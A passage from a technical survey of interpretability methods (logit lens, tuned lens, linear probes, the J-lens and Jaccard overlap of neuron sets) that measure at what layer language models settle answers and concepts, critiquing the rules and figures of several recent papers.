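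These results are evidence that prediction depth is a property of the example and not just of the lens. But neither measure depends on the answer being right. Pythia 12B scored 21.4% on LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions where guessing would score 25%, and the correlation was still 0.50. On such a task, both measures probably reflect how strongly a question triggers some fixed preference among the options.

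### A decision layer for multiple-choice questions

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for a single layer at which a model's choice of option becomes fixed. They used the logit lens on four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and took 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets. At every layer, they ranked the four option letters and ignored the rest of the vocabulary.

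They describe the hard decision layer as the layer after which the order of the options stays stable. Their formula instead takes the option that the model finally chooses, averages its rank over all questions at each layer, and picks the layer with the largest drop in that average. (As printed, the subtraction would find the largest increase, but the text and results use the decrease.) This steepest-change rule does not require the order to stay stable afterwards.

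In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the difference hardly matters. The decision layer was layer 25, counting from 1, on all four datasets. On QASC, a set of school science questions, the average rank of the final choice fell from 2.31 at layer 24 to 1.04 at layer 25. A random order would give 2.5. An average of 1.04 means that the final choice already ranked first on at least 96% of the questions. Accuracy rose from 31% before the decision layer to 70% after it, close to the 72% at the output.

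The name "decision layer" fits Llama-3.1-8B less well. The steepest drop came at layer 18 of 32 on three datasets and at layer 23 on the fourth. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the average rank at layer 18 was still 1.97. Since no rank can be worse than 4, some other option must have ranked first on at least 32% of the questions. The paper suggests that models could drop the layers after the decision layer without losing performance on multiple-choice questions, but in its own results, Llama's accuracy on QASC was 59% after the decision layer and 74% at the end.

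The layer mostly stayed in the same place under other changes. It did not move when questions had three or five options instead of four. Fine-tuning on 8,000 to 10,000 examples per dataset moved it in only one of eight cases, when Llama's layer on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, went from 23 to 18. With Roman numerals as labels, Qwen's layer was still 25, but accuracy there was only 57%, against 77% at the final layer. More of the improvement now came after the "decision", which again shows that the steepest change need not be the last important one.

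Accuracy before the decision layer was often close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's choice may not have formed yet, or the logit lens may have failed to detect it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not repeat the measurement with a tuned lens. They point out that earlier layers might represent the choice in another form, such as a lower-case "b" or the word "second", which a ranking of capital letters would miss.

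### The onset of a readable answer

A sudden jump also appears without any lens. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four instruction-tuned models 2,256 factual questions with only 62 possible answers, such as the country a person is a citizen of. At each layer, Rana averaged the hidden states of all the questions that a model gave the same answer to. The state for a new question counted as readable if it lay closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give. Because this method compares hidden states only within a layer, changes of basis between layers do not affect it.

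The onset layer is the first layer at which the share of readable questions is at least halfway from chance to its peak. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 (counting layers from 1) and later peaked at 94%, so the onset was layer 15, 47% of the way through the model. The onset was 62% of the way through Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B, and 71% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B.

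The halfway threshold is arbitrary, but the jump means the result depends little on it. With chance at about 6%, any threshold between roughly 30% and 70% of the distance would have given layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, though a threshold of 95% would have given a later layer. The states kept gathering around their averages for about ten layers after the onset, so an answer becomes readable at the onset while its representation is still changing.

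Rana then tested whether the models use this information. On questions that a model had answered wrongly, Rana shifted the state from the average for the wrong answer towards the average for the right one. Before the onset, these shifts corrected at most 1% of the answers. At 90% of the depth they corrected 83–97%, while random shifts of the same length corrected 2–4%. The shifts grow with depth because the averages move apart, but size alone does not explain the change. Rana also tried half-size shifts at the first depth tested at or after the onset. These were about as large as the full shifts just before the onset, but they corrected 4–16% of the answers rather than at most 1%.

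In the layer before the onset, however, 28–35% of questions were already readable, compared with 6–8% when Rana shuffled the answers. The jump at the onset was also much smaller for questions about sports (7–19 points) than for questions about countries, cities and languages (41–52 points). The onset may therefore be sharp mainly for answers that are names.

### Answers that never enter the top ten

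*MechLens* (Gao, 2026) reports a much later depth for facts. Gao used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and followed the first token of the correct answer through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Gao defined the depth as the first layer at which the logit lens ranked that token in the top ten. For 85.9% of the questions, the token was not in the top ten at any layer before the last. Gao concludes that factual knowledge crystallises abruptly at the final layer.

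The rule does not support that conclusion, because it assigns the last layer to every answer that has not entered the top ten earlier. Some of these answers enter the top ten at the last layer, but others never enter it and so do not crystallise at any layer. The published breakdown combines both kinds in one row, labelled "final / never".

The second group could be large. TruthfulQA questions invite wrong answers, and a model that knows the fact may phrase it differently from the reference answer, starting with another token. On Gao's control task, sentiment in film reviews, the rate of "late" answers was 100% for Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B. Gao left both models out of that comparison because they could not do the task without worked examples. Failure on the factual questions could also account for part of the 85.9%.

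#### Could the lens explain it?

To rule out a failure of the logit lens, Gao trained a tuned lens on 2,000 text samples and repeated the measurement. The rate was 85.7%, almost the same as with the logit lens.

The two lenses give about the same rate of early answers, but mostly for different questions. They gave the same layer for 74.9% of the questions. This figure includes every answer that was late under both, so at least 10.8% of all answers were early under the logit lens but late under the tuned lens, out of the 14.1% that were early under the logit lens. The reported averages imply that the early answers entered at about layer 23 under the logit lens and layer 8 under the tuned lens. Some of the tuned lens's early entries may be common first words that it shows by default.

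Gao also removed the final normalisation and found the same depths, as expected, since that step only rescales each state. Multiplying the normalised state by 1.5 should not change the order of the tokens either, unless the model adds a constant to its logits. But Gao reports that it raised the rate from 85.9% to 95.7%, probably because of a detail of the implementation.

Only 0.5% of Qwen's answers on the sentiment task were late, which is better evidence that the lens can read this model's intermediate layers. But a sentiment label can enter the top ten because the prompt calls for one, before the model has computed whether the answer is positive or negative. The low rate therefore shows that the lens can find expected words at intermediate layers, but not whether it could find a particular fact there.

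Lens failure may explain part of the 85.9%, but the rule is a problem even with a perfect lens. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of answers that arrive at the last layer. It varies widely between models, from 27.1% in Mistral-7B to 93.4% in Pythia-6.9B, and it fell to 37.3% in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Instruction tuning may change how a model begins its answer as well as when it retrieves the fact. Gao's finding that answers in categories such as history all have a depth of exactly 28, while answers about logical falsehoods average 22.1, needs the same caution, because a category in which the tracked token never appears would also have a depth of exactly 28.

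### Correct answers that later layers suppress

First appearance and prediction depth differ most when a correct answer becomes the top prediction and is later replaced. Belrose and colleagues found this pattern when they gave models worked examples with wrong labels, extending an earlier experiment by Halawi and colleagues. On a task about how two sentences relate, the accuracy of BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models peaked at around 40–45% at an intermediate layer, then fell to chance by the final layer. The false examples seem to have overridden better answers from earlier layers.

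Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about counting letters in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and most of the models did little better. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1.

Linear probes could nevertheless read the count from the hidden states. Accuracy was above 80% at most layers when the probe read the last token of the word. It was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information was lost between the two positions.

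To find where the answer went wrong, Datta and colleagues took about 100 prompts that a model had answered incorrectly and used the logit lens to measure a gap at each layer:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer}).$$

The gap widened towards the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention in the last layer added about 9 percentage points and the last MLP about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the widening came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that late components suppress the correct answer.

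A widening gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct answers is weak evidence of suppression, because the choice of prompts almost guarantees that the gap will widen. The model answers these prompts wrongly, and its answer has the highest probability at the last layer, so the gap must end above zero. It starts near zero because both probabilities are usually close to zero in early layers. In the invented trajectory, the correct answer, A, leads at layers 4 and 6, and the gap between the wrong answer, B, and A ends at 0.87. If A had stayed below 0.03 throughout, the gap would still have ended near 0.9, even though there would have been no correct answer to suppress.

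The experiment shows that the models hold information about the count and that late components favour a wrong answer. To show suppression, one would need to find that the correct token had a higher probability or better rank at an earlier layer, preferably with a comparison on prompts that the model answers correctly. Balogh's count of tokens that the last MLP removed from first place is closer to that test, but it concerns ordinary text and a different model.

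### Reporting a depth

The studies above include several measurements of the same or closely related models. The table gives the measured depths as fractions of the number of layers.

| Model | Rule | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Readability covers half the distance to its peak | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Steepest drop in the rank of the final option (three of four datasets) | 56% |
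| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | Mean entry of the correct token into the top ten, with "never" as the last layer | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Readability covers half the distance to its peak | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mean entry of the correct token into the top ten, with "never" as the last layer | 91% |

The questions and prompts vary along with the rules, so the table does not isolate the effect of the rule. It does show that a depth means little unless the report also states the rule, the token the rule tracks and the lens.

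A distribution over tokens or questions is more informative than an average. Gao's average depth for Qwen2.5-7B, 27.3 of 28 layers, combines a large group of answers assigned to layer 28 with a small group near layer 23, and hardly any answers entered in between. A histogram would show both groups, and a separate bar for "never" would separate failures from late answers.

Fractions of total depth make models of different sizes easier to compare, but the layer number should appear beside them. One layer is 8% of a 12-layer model and 2% of a 48-layer model, so the same fraction can be much less precise for the smaller model. When numbering starts at 0, the fraction for the output of layer $L$ in a model with $n$ layers is $(L+1)/n$. The output of layer 7 in GPT-2 small is therefore 67% of the way through, while 7/12 would give 58%.

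The result should also be reported for at least one other threshold and one other lens. In Gao's data, 100% of the answers were late for k = 1, 85.9% for k = 10 and 64.7% for k = 100, so the rate depends strongly on k. Two lenses with similar averages may still disagree on individual cases, so these should be compared too.

Confidence intervals need to account for the dependence between neighbouring tokens and between related questions. Balogh calculated them by resampling whole text sequences, and Rana resampled the subjects of the questions. With only 100 questions, as in the hard-decision study, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Qwen3-4B's increase on MMLU-Pro from 58% at the decision layer to 61% at the end could therefore be chance.

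A usable statement for GPT-2 small would be that, on Wikipedia text, the tuned lens ranked the correct token first by layer 7 (of layers 0–11) for 28.3% of tokens, only after layer 7 for 18.6%, and at no layer for 53.0%. The statement would also include the accuracy at the last layer, which was 39.0%.

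## Locating concepts that are not the next token

The logit lens and the tuned lens describe a hidden state by the words that might come next, so they can miss a concept the model represents but does not output. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues with "The platform". The model may represent the quotation as toxic while predicting the neutral word "removed". To find such a concept, researchers train a linear probe at every layer or measure how far apart the hidden states of two kinds of text lie. They can also use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look for words the model might output later. The depths these methods give often differ from the depth of the prediction, and from each other.

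The toy model from earlier sections shows how a lens can miss a concept. If its residual stream has a third coordinate that records toxicity, and all three token vectors are zero there, the logit lens gives the same logits for the states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 3): 2, 1 and −3 for A, B and C. A probe along the third coordinate gives scores of 0 and 3. In real models, the token vectors are rarely all zero along a direction. But if toxicity only raises "offensive" from rank 20,000 to rank 900, a list of top tokens will not show it.

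### Training a probe at every layer

The procedure for one concept is:

1. Collect texts with and without the concept, matched as closely as possible in other respects.
2. Choose a token position and store the hidden state there after every layer.
3. Hold out part of the texts, using the same split for all layers.
4. Train a separate linear classifier on each layer's states.
5. Record the accuracy on the held-out texts and the mean score of each class.
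6. Repeat the procedure with shuffled labels, and test the original probes on a different dataset.

Palit and colleagues used 5,000 texts of each kind, none longer than 60 tokens, and held out a fifth of them. They read the state at the last token and pointed the probe from one class average to the other:

$$\theta = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\|\mu^+ - \mu^-\|},$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average state for texts with the concept and $\mu^-$ the average for those without it. To measure accuracy they adjusted this direction for the way states vary within each class. Their accuracy and score curves therefore come from slightly different probes.

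Held-out texts are essential because a linear classifier on Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream can usually separate 2,305 sentences perfectly, even when their labels are random. With shuffled labels, held-out accuracy should fall to 50%, and a higher figure means that information is leaking between the training and held-out sets.

Matching the texts is harder. For toxicity, Palit and colleagues paired each toxic sentence with a harmless rewrite on the same topic, which they argue prevents the probe from relying on topical keywords. But the rewrites also remove the swear words, and the two first-layer features that carry most of the toxicity signal respond to insults and expletives, so the probe may mostly detect offensive vocabulary. For truthfulness, they mixed statements about cities, translations and counterfactuals so that the probe would not simply learn geography, but one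 of its most informative features still fires on place names.

A useful baseline is a classifier trained on the average of each text's token embeddings, which capture the words but not their context. If this classifier reaches 90% accuracy, then 90% accuracy at layer 3 shows only that attention has carried information about the words to the last position.

### Accuracy, score and the belief point

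A probe's score can rise while its accuracy stays the same. This happens, for example, if the average scores of two classes go from 1 and −1 to 10 and −10, and the spread within each class also grows tenfold.

High accuracy can also persist long after the model has computed the concept, because the residual stream carries earlier results forward. Palit and colleagues therefore look for the layer at which the model adds the concept fastest, which they call the belief point. They define it as the layer with the largest single-step rise in the mean score of texts that have the concept. In practice they also require accuracy at that layer to be within 2–8% of its peak.

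| Concept | Belief point, Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Belief point, Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | Accuracy there, Gemma | Accuracy there, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 22 | 14 | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Truthfulness | 14 | 1 | 88.2% | 55.2% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 15 | 80.1% | 63.0% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 9 | 87.6% | 76.5% |

Toxicity has a late belief point in both models, although probes can classify it well from the early layers. A classifier could therefore use a layer much earlier than 22.

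The value of 1 for truthfulness in Llama is not evidence that small models represent truthfulness in their early layers. The probe's accuracy of 55.2% on 2,000 held-out texts is distinguishable from guessing, since the standard error is about 1.1 points, but it is too low to be of much practical use. Accuracy for this concept also barely changes with depth, so most layers meet the requirement to be near the peak.

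The rule has a more general weakness, because it looks at only one class. Suppose the mean score rises from 4 to 10 for toxic texts and from 2 to 8 for harmless ones. The rule registers a rise of 6, but the classes are no further apart than before. Hidden states tend to grow longer with depth, and this can also raise the score. Subtracting the other class's mean score solves the first problem. For this type of probe, the difference is the distance between the class averages:

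$$\theta\cdot\mu^+ - \theta\cdot\mu^- = \|\mu^+ - \mu^-\|.$$

Dividing that distance by the spread within the classes deals with the second.

In Gemma, the score for multi-step reasoning questions fell below its starting value between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. The belief point therefore marks a recovery from a dip, which can be seen only by looking at the whole curve.

### Removing the features behind a score

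If a concept and the next token rely on different features, removing the features behind one should leave the other intact. Palit and colleagues tested this on 50 prompts per concept. For each prompt they built two attribution graphs at the belief point, one for the probe's score and one for the logit of the predicted token. They then removed the sparse features that appeared in only one of the graphs.

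| Model and concept | Score before | Without probe-only features | Without output-only features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3; token changes in 0% | 101.8; token changes in 100% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8; token changes in 25% | 41.8; token changes in 100% |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10; token changes in 0% | 0.43; token changes in 100% |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11; token changes in 0% | 0.09; token changes in 100% |

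For toxicity, the separation is clear in both models, and the number of removed features does not explain it. The output-only set was larger in Gemma (about 347 features against 190) but smaller in Llama (203 against 244), and the pattern was the same in both.

The way the features were selected partly explains the result. Each graph keeps the features responsible for 80% of the effect on its target, so a feature missing from the probe's graph should have little effect on the probe. But the graphs are only linear approximations, so finding that the pattern holds when the features are actually removed is still informative. There is no comparison with randomly chosen features.

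Some features common to both graphs affect both the concept score and the next token, so Palit and colleagues overstate the separation when they conclude that the model represents a concept and produces its output through separate circuits. In Gemma, removing the shared toxicity features changed the next token on 38% of prompts and lowered the score by 66.0, slightly more than the 61.2 from removing the probe-only features. For truthfulness, removing the shared features lowered the score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed the next token on 67% of prompts.

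Several other cases are weak:

- For truthfulness in Llama there were only about 11 probe-only features, and removing them had no measurable effect.
- For reasoning in Gemma, the test prompts had an average score of −21.4, which puts them on the "no reasoning" side of the probe. Removing the probe-only features moved this to −16.4.
- For sentiment in Llama, the score went from −0.47 to +2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in magnitude, but the new score is five times as far from zero, on the other side.

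The toxicity result is still good evidence that we cannot use the depth of a prediction as a proxy for the depth of a concept. But the test covers only the next token, so the toxicity features might affect what the model generates a sentence later.

### Several zones instead of one layer

A single belief point also assumes that a concept forms once. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, drops this assumption and divides the whole depth of a model into zones, each built around a peak in how well the concept's two classes separate. Henry studied seven concepts, such as negation, causation and credibility, in 35 models. The separation at layer $L$ is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical spread within the classes:

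$$S(L) = \frac{\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B\right)}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the variance within a class, summed over all coordinates. The measure needs no classifier, so it takes little compute, but $S$ can fall even when a probe stays just as accurate. Suppose the class averages are 2 apart and the total variance within each class is 4, so $S$ is 1. If the next layer adds an outlier dimension with a variance of 96 that is unrelated to the concept, $S$ drops to 2/√100, or 0.2, even though a probe can ignore that dimension and classify just as accurately.

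To find the zones, Henry locates the peaks of $S$ and cuts the curve at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. The first zone starts at the first layer and the last ends at the last layer, so every layer belongs to some zone. On average, a concept had 2.20 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, $S$ for the order of events in time peaked at layers 4 and 12. In the 48-layer GPT-2-XL, $S$ for credibility peaked at layers 9 and 45, while causation had one zone covering the entire model.

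Two further measurements describe the curve. Velocity is the change in $S$ from one layer to the next, after smoothing over three layers. Coherence $C$ is the share of the total variance that lies along the single direction of greatest variance. High coherence does not guarantee that this direction separates the classes, so it means little when $S$ is low. Henry combines coherence with the height and width of a peak to score each zone:

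$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar S}\times\left(1+\frac{C_{\text{peak}}}{\bar C}\right)\times\sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{N}},$$

where prominence is the peak's height above the higher of the two low points beside it, bars denote averages over all layers, and $N$ is the number of layers. A peak with a prominence of 0.2, in a model with an average separation of 0.5, scores 0.4 × 2 × 0.71 = 0.57 if its coherence is average and its zone covers half the model. In Pythia-1.4B, the two peaks for the order of events scored 0.47 and 0.65.

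The number of zones depends on the minimum size a peak must have to count. When Henry lowered this minimum from 10% to 0.5% of the highest separation, the total number of zones for the seven concepts in GPT-2-XL rose from 7 to 10.

When a concept has several peaks, the direction that separates the classes changes from one peak to another. The average cosine between the directions at a shallow peak and a deep one ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts. Random directions would give about 0.02, so the two are related but far from identical. Henry leaves open whether the model has two representations or one that rotates gradually. Either way, the concept has not crystallised in the strict sense at the first peak, and a probe trained there may fail at the second.

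Henry expected the shallow peaks to reflect individual words and the deep ones to reflect context. The directions at both sets of peaks had a cosine of only about 0.02 with the embeddings of related words, so the test did not support this idea.

Another prediction was that concepts would appear in the same order in different models. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported a median rank correlation of 0.47 between each model's order and the average order. The August version withdraws that result. Taking each concept's depth from its highest-scoring zone gives a correlation of 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Taking it from the zone with the tallest peak gives 0.43. Both figures come from the same models and curves, so whether concepts have a consistent order depends on which zone is used to measure their depth.

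### Reading unspoken words with the J-lens

Probes and zones can only find a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. The J-lens needs no labelled texts and can bring up a concept that nobody was looking for. Its source, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, builds it from derivatives. The Jacobian of the final state with respect to an earlier one is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of the final state moves when each coordinate of the earlier state moves slightly. The J-lens averages these matrices over 1,000 texts:

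$$J_L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{last},\,t'}}{\partial h_{L,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

where $t$ is the position of the state and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The reading is then

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_L h_L)).$$

If $J_L$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the toy model whose last layer rotates the state, the Jacobian is that rotation, so the J-lens corrects for the change of coordinates and recovers the right answer without training on any outputs. In the version whose later layers add a constant, the J-lens leaves the constant out because its derivative is zero, so it doesn't correct for a missing average.

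Including later positions makes the J-lens respond to words that a state might lead the model to say at some point, even if they do not come next. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one context.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on prompts with an unstated intermediate step. On "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

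The J-lens can also reveal something close to the silent recognition of toxicity. While Opus 4.5 was reading fabricated search results from an automated auditor, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model's reply ignored the results. Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens captures much of the same content, but less reliably, especially in earlier layers.

#### At which depths it works

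Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so the depths they give as percentages are precise only to about four points. They divide the model into three parts. Before about 38% of the model's depth, the J-lens shows little that makes sense. From 38% to 92%, it shows abstract concepts that often stay in place over several neighbouring tokens. After that, it mainly shows the next token.

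An empty reading in the first third could mean that the lens fails there. However, an experiment that does not use the lens suggests that the model does change near 38% of the way through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, then measured how close the resulting state was to the state each country produces alone. In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% onwards, it stayed close to one country until the mixture reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. The experiment covers only one kind of concept, but it clearly shows a representation settling over a narrow range of layers.

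A concept can be present in the model without appearing in the J-lens. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines of text at the right width, which requires some record of the line's length, yet no number appears in the J-lens while the model does this. Numbers do appear when someone asks for the length. The J-lens also has no direction for concepts that a single token cannot name.

A concept can also appear in the J-lens when the model isn't using it for the current task. "Spanish" appears while the model continues a Spanish passage, but the model still writes Spanish if "Spanish" is swapped for "French". The same swap does change the model's answer when it is asked which language the passage is in. The J-lens is best suited to finding the layer where a concept becomes available for the model to report or reason with, which may be later than the layer where the model first represents it.

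### The failed replication on GPT-2

In the blog post mentioned earlier, the J-lens gave the model's own next token a worse rank than the logit lens did at every layer tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and better by a single rank at the other. The gap was large. In one version for GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median rank was above 9,000 at each of the first three layers and reached single digits only at the last.

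A coding error is unlikely to be the cause. With the identity matrix in place of $J_L$, the author's code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched the effects of small changes made directly to the network.

The choice of test partly explains the failure. Even in Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens almost never identifies the next token in the early layers, so poor ranks there are expected. The author also tested words one to five tokens further ahead, which is closer to the method's purpose. The J-lens again did worse, by 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 small, which means it gave those words probabilities at least 3,000 times lower. In GPT-2 medium the gap was smaller, about 5 nats for the nearest word and 7 for those further away. Neither test covered unspoken intermediate concepts such as "spider".

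The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so $J_L$ has little to correct, and any error in estimating it can make the reading worse. The author fitted $J_L$ on 30 texts, compared with 1,000 in the original work. Using 150 texts barely changed the result, so too little data is probably not the main reason.

A more promising explanation is that a few unusual positions distort the average. One setting appears to control how many tokens the average leaves out at the start of each text. Raising it from 0 to 32 improved the average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still did worse at every layer.

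Finally, GPT-2 small and medium may be too small to hold the kind of content that the J-lens finds in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large models and say they do not know whether smaller ones have an equivalent.

The replication is good evidence against using the J-lens to find where next-token predictions settle in these two models, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the J-lens can find unspoken concepts. A fairer test would be to give two-step questions to an open model that can answer them, and compare how highly each lens ranks the known intermediate word at every layer.

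## Measuring the overlap of neuron sets

Lenses and probes read a word or a concept from a hidden state. Another way to look for crystallisation is to list the units that are active at each layer and measure how much the lists overlap. If the list stops changing at layer 9, the computation may have settled there. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, is easy to compute, but its scores can be misread. Two unrelated units can score 0.82, and a score of 0.07 can be well above chance. In one common design, the score climbs to 0.9 even if every layer adds as much as the one before.

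### The formula and five decisions

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number of distinct members they have between them:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If A contains units 2, 5, 7 and 9, and B contains units 5, 7, 9, 11 and 14, they share three of six distinct units, so $J$ is 0.5. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. The formula divides zero by zero for two empty sets, and some code returns 1 in that case.

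A measurement requires five decisions:

1. Choose the units, such as MLP neurons, sparse features or connections between components.
2. Choose a membership rule. A unit might belong to the set if it is among the $k$ most active, if its activation passes a threshold, or if its attribution score (an estimate of its contribution to a chosen output) is large enough.
3. Choose which pairs of sets to compare.
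4. Work out what score unrelated sets would get.
5. Define "stable", for example as a similarity of at least 0.9 from some layer onwards.

A top-$k$ rule makes every set the same size, which keeps the chance overlap constant, but it includes $k$ units even when fewer matter. With a threshold, set sizes can vary with depth, and the chance overlap varies with them.

Whether the sets look stable depends on which layers are compared. Suppose each layer's set has 100 units, and each new layer replaces five of the original ones. Neighbouring sets share 95 of their 105 distinct units, a similarity of 0.90, so they look stable from the start. After ten such layers, only 50 of the original units remain, and the similarity to the first set is 50/150, or 0.33. Comparing every layer with the final layer as well as with its neighbour reveals this drift.

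### Neuron numbers mean nothing across layers

The order of neurons within an MLP is arbitrary, so neuron 17 in layer 5 has no relation to neuron 17 in layer 6. Comparing the two layers by the overlap between the indices of their active neurons is therefore invalid.

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) explains why the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary. Each neuron has a row of incoming weights and a column of outgoing weights, and reordering the rows and columns in the same way leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer with $M$ neurons therefore has $M!$ equivalent orderings. The same holds for an MLP in a transformer, because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and its second matrix adds up their contributions.

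If neurons are numbered arbitrarily, the 100 most active neurons in layer 5 of GPT-2 small and the 100 most active in layer 6 have an expected similarity of about 0.017. Renumbering layer 6 so that its active neurons have the same numbers as those in layer 5 would raise the similarity to 1 without changing the model's outputs, and a different renumbering would lower it to 0. The score therefore depends on the numbering and gives no information about what the two layers compute. Separately trained dictionaries of sparse features have the same problem.

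Coordinates of the residual stream, by contrast, can be compared across layers because each layer adds its output to the same coordinates. Coordinate 17 after layer 5 is therefore directly connected to coordinate 17 after layer 6. However, a few outlier dimensions may stay in the top $k$ at every layer and raise the overlap. It helps to check which kind of unit a paper means by "neuron". *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026), for example, uses the word for a coordinate of the hidden state.

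### Firing sets over the same inputs

One solution is to compare the inputs that activate each unit. Run the same text through the model and record the token positions at which each unit fires. These positions mean the same thing for every layer, and even for two models with the same tokenizer. Kutomanov writes the similarity of units $j$ and $l$ as

$$J(j,l)=\frac{\sum_s s_j\,s_l}{\sum_s \max(s_j,s_l)},$$

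where $s_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ fires on input $s$ and 0 otherwise. If a neuron in layer 5 fires at positions 3, 8, 20 and 41, and one in layer 6 fires at 8, 20, 41 and 77, their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Ecologists use the same index for species that live in the same places, and *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* develops significance tests for it.

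To compare whole layers, a researcher can find each unit's best match in the other layer and report the share of matches above a threshold. Several units may then have the same best match. Kutomanov avoids this by pairing units one to one.

The measured overlap depends on what counts as firing. A higher cut-off can greatly shrink a firing set, as it did for one of Balogh's neurons. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* studies units whose activations can be negative, and repeats its comparison with three rules: any nonzero value, positive values only and negative values only.

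Measuring the overlap of rare features also takes a lot of text. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs (2024)* counted how often sparse features in neighbouring layers fired together. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs fired together no more than ten times in 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens this fell to 86%, so the smaller sample would have made many pairs look unrelated only because they had too few chances to fire together.

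Researchers can also match sparse features by the cosine between their directions. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary? (2026)* uses 0.3 as the minimum cosine for a close match across layers, which is three times the average for random pairs. That average is a lenient baseline for judging a best match, because the highest of thousands of random cosines will be well above it.

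### One layer's active set on different inputs

A neuron number refers to the same neuron for every prompt within a layer, so a researcher can compare the sets of neurons that two prompts activate at that layer. The researcher can then repeat this at every layer and plot the average similarity by depth. Suppose "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is" share 60 of their 100 most active neurons at layer 3. Their similarity is the 60 shared neurons divided by the 140 distinct neurons in the two sets, or 0.43.

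This curve shows how strongly each layer distinguishes between the prompts, but it does not directly show when an answer settles. A high value could mean that the layer represents "a question about capitals" in both cases, or that the same neurons are active on almost any text.

The right baseline is therefore the overlap between unrelated prompts. If 40 neurons are in the top 100 on every input and the other 60 are random, two unrelated prompts will have a similarity of about 0.26. Comparing 0.43 with the 0.017 expected from random sets would greatly exaggerate how much the two questions about capitals have in common. The baseline must also be measured at each layer, because the number of neurons that are always in the top 100 may change with depth.

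### Shared dictionaries and attribution graphs

Another option is to train one dictionary on the hidden states of all layers. Each unit then has the same direction at every layer, so the sets of active units can be compared directly. But because of basis drift, a concept might activate unit 17 in early layers and unit 902 in later ones, which would lower the overlap even though the model represented the concept throughout. The overlap can also be too high, because the residual stream carries old information forward and can keep a unit active even when no later layer uses that information.

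Attribution graphs allow a similar comparison. Each node is a sparse feature at a particular layer, so "feature 17 of layer 5" is the same node in a graph that ends at layer 8 and in one that ends at layer 9. Researchers can therefore compare the two graphs' node sets without matching units. However, the later graph can contain nodes from one more layer, which raises the similarity, as described below.

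### Nearest neighbours among the inputs

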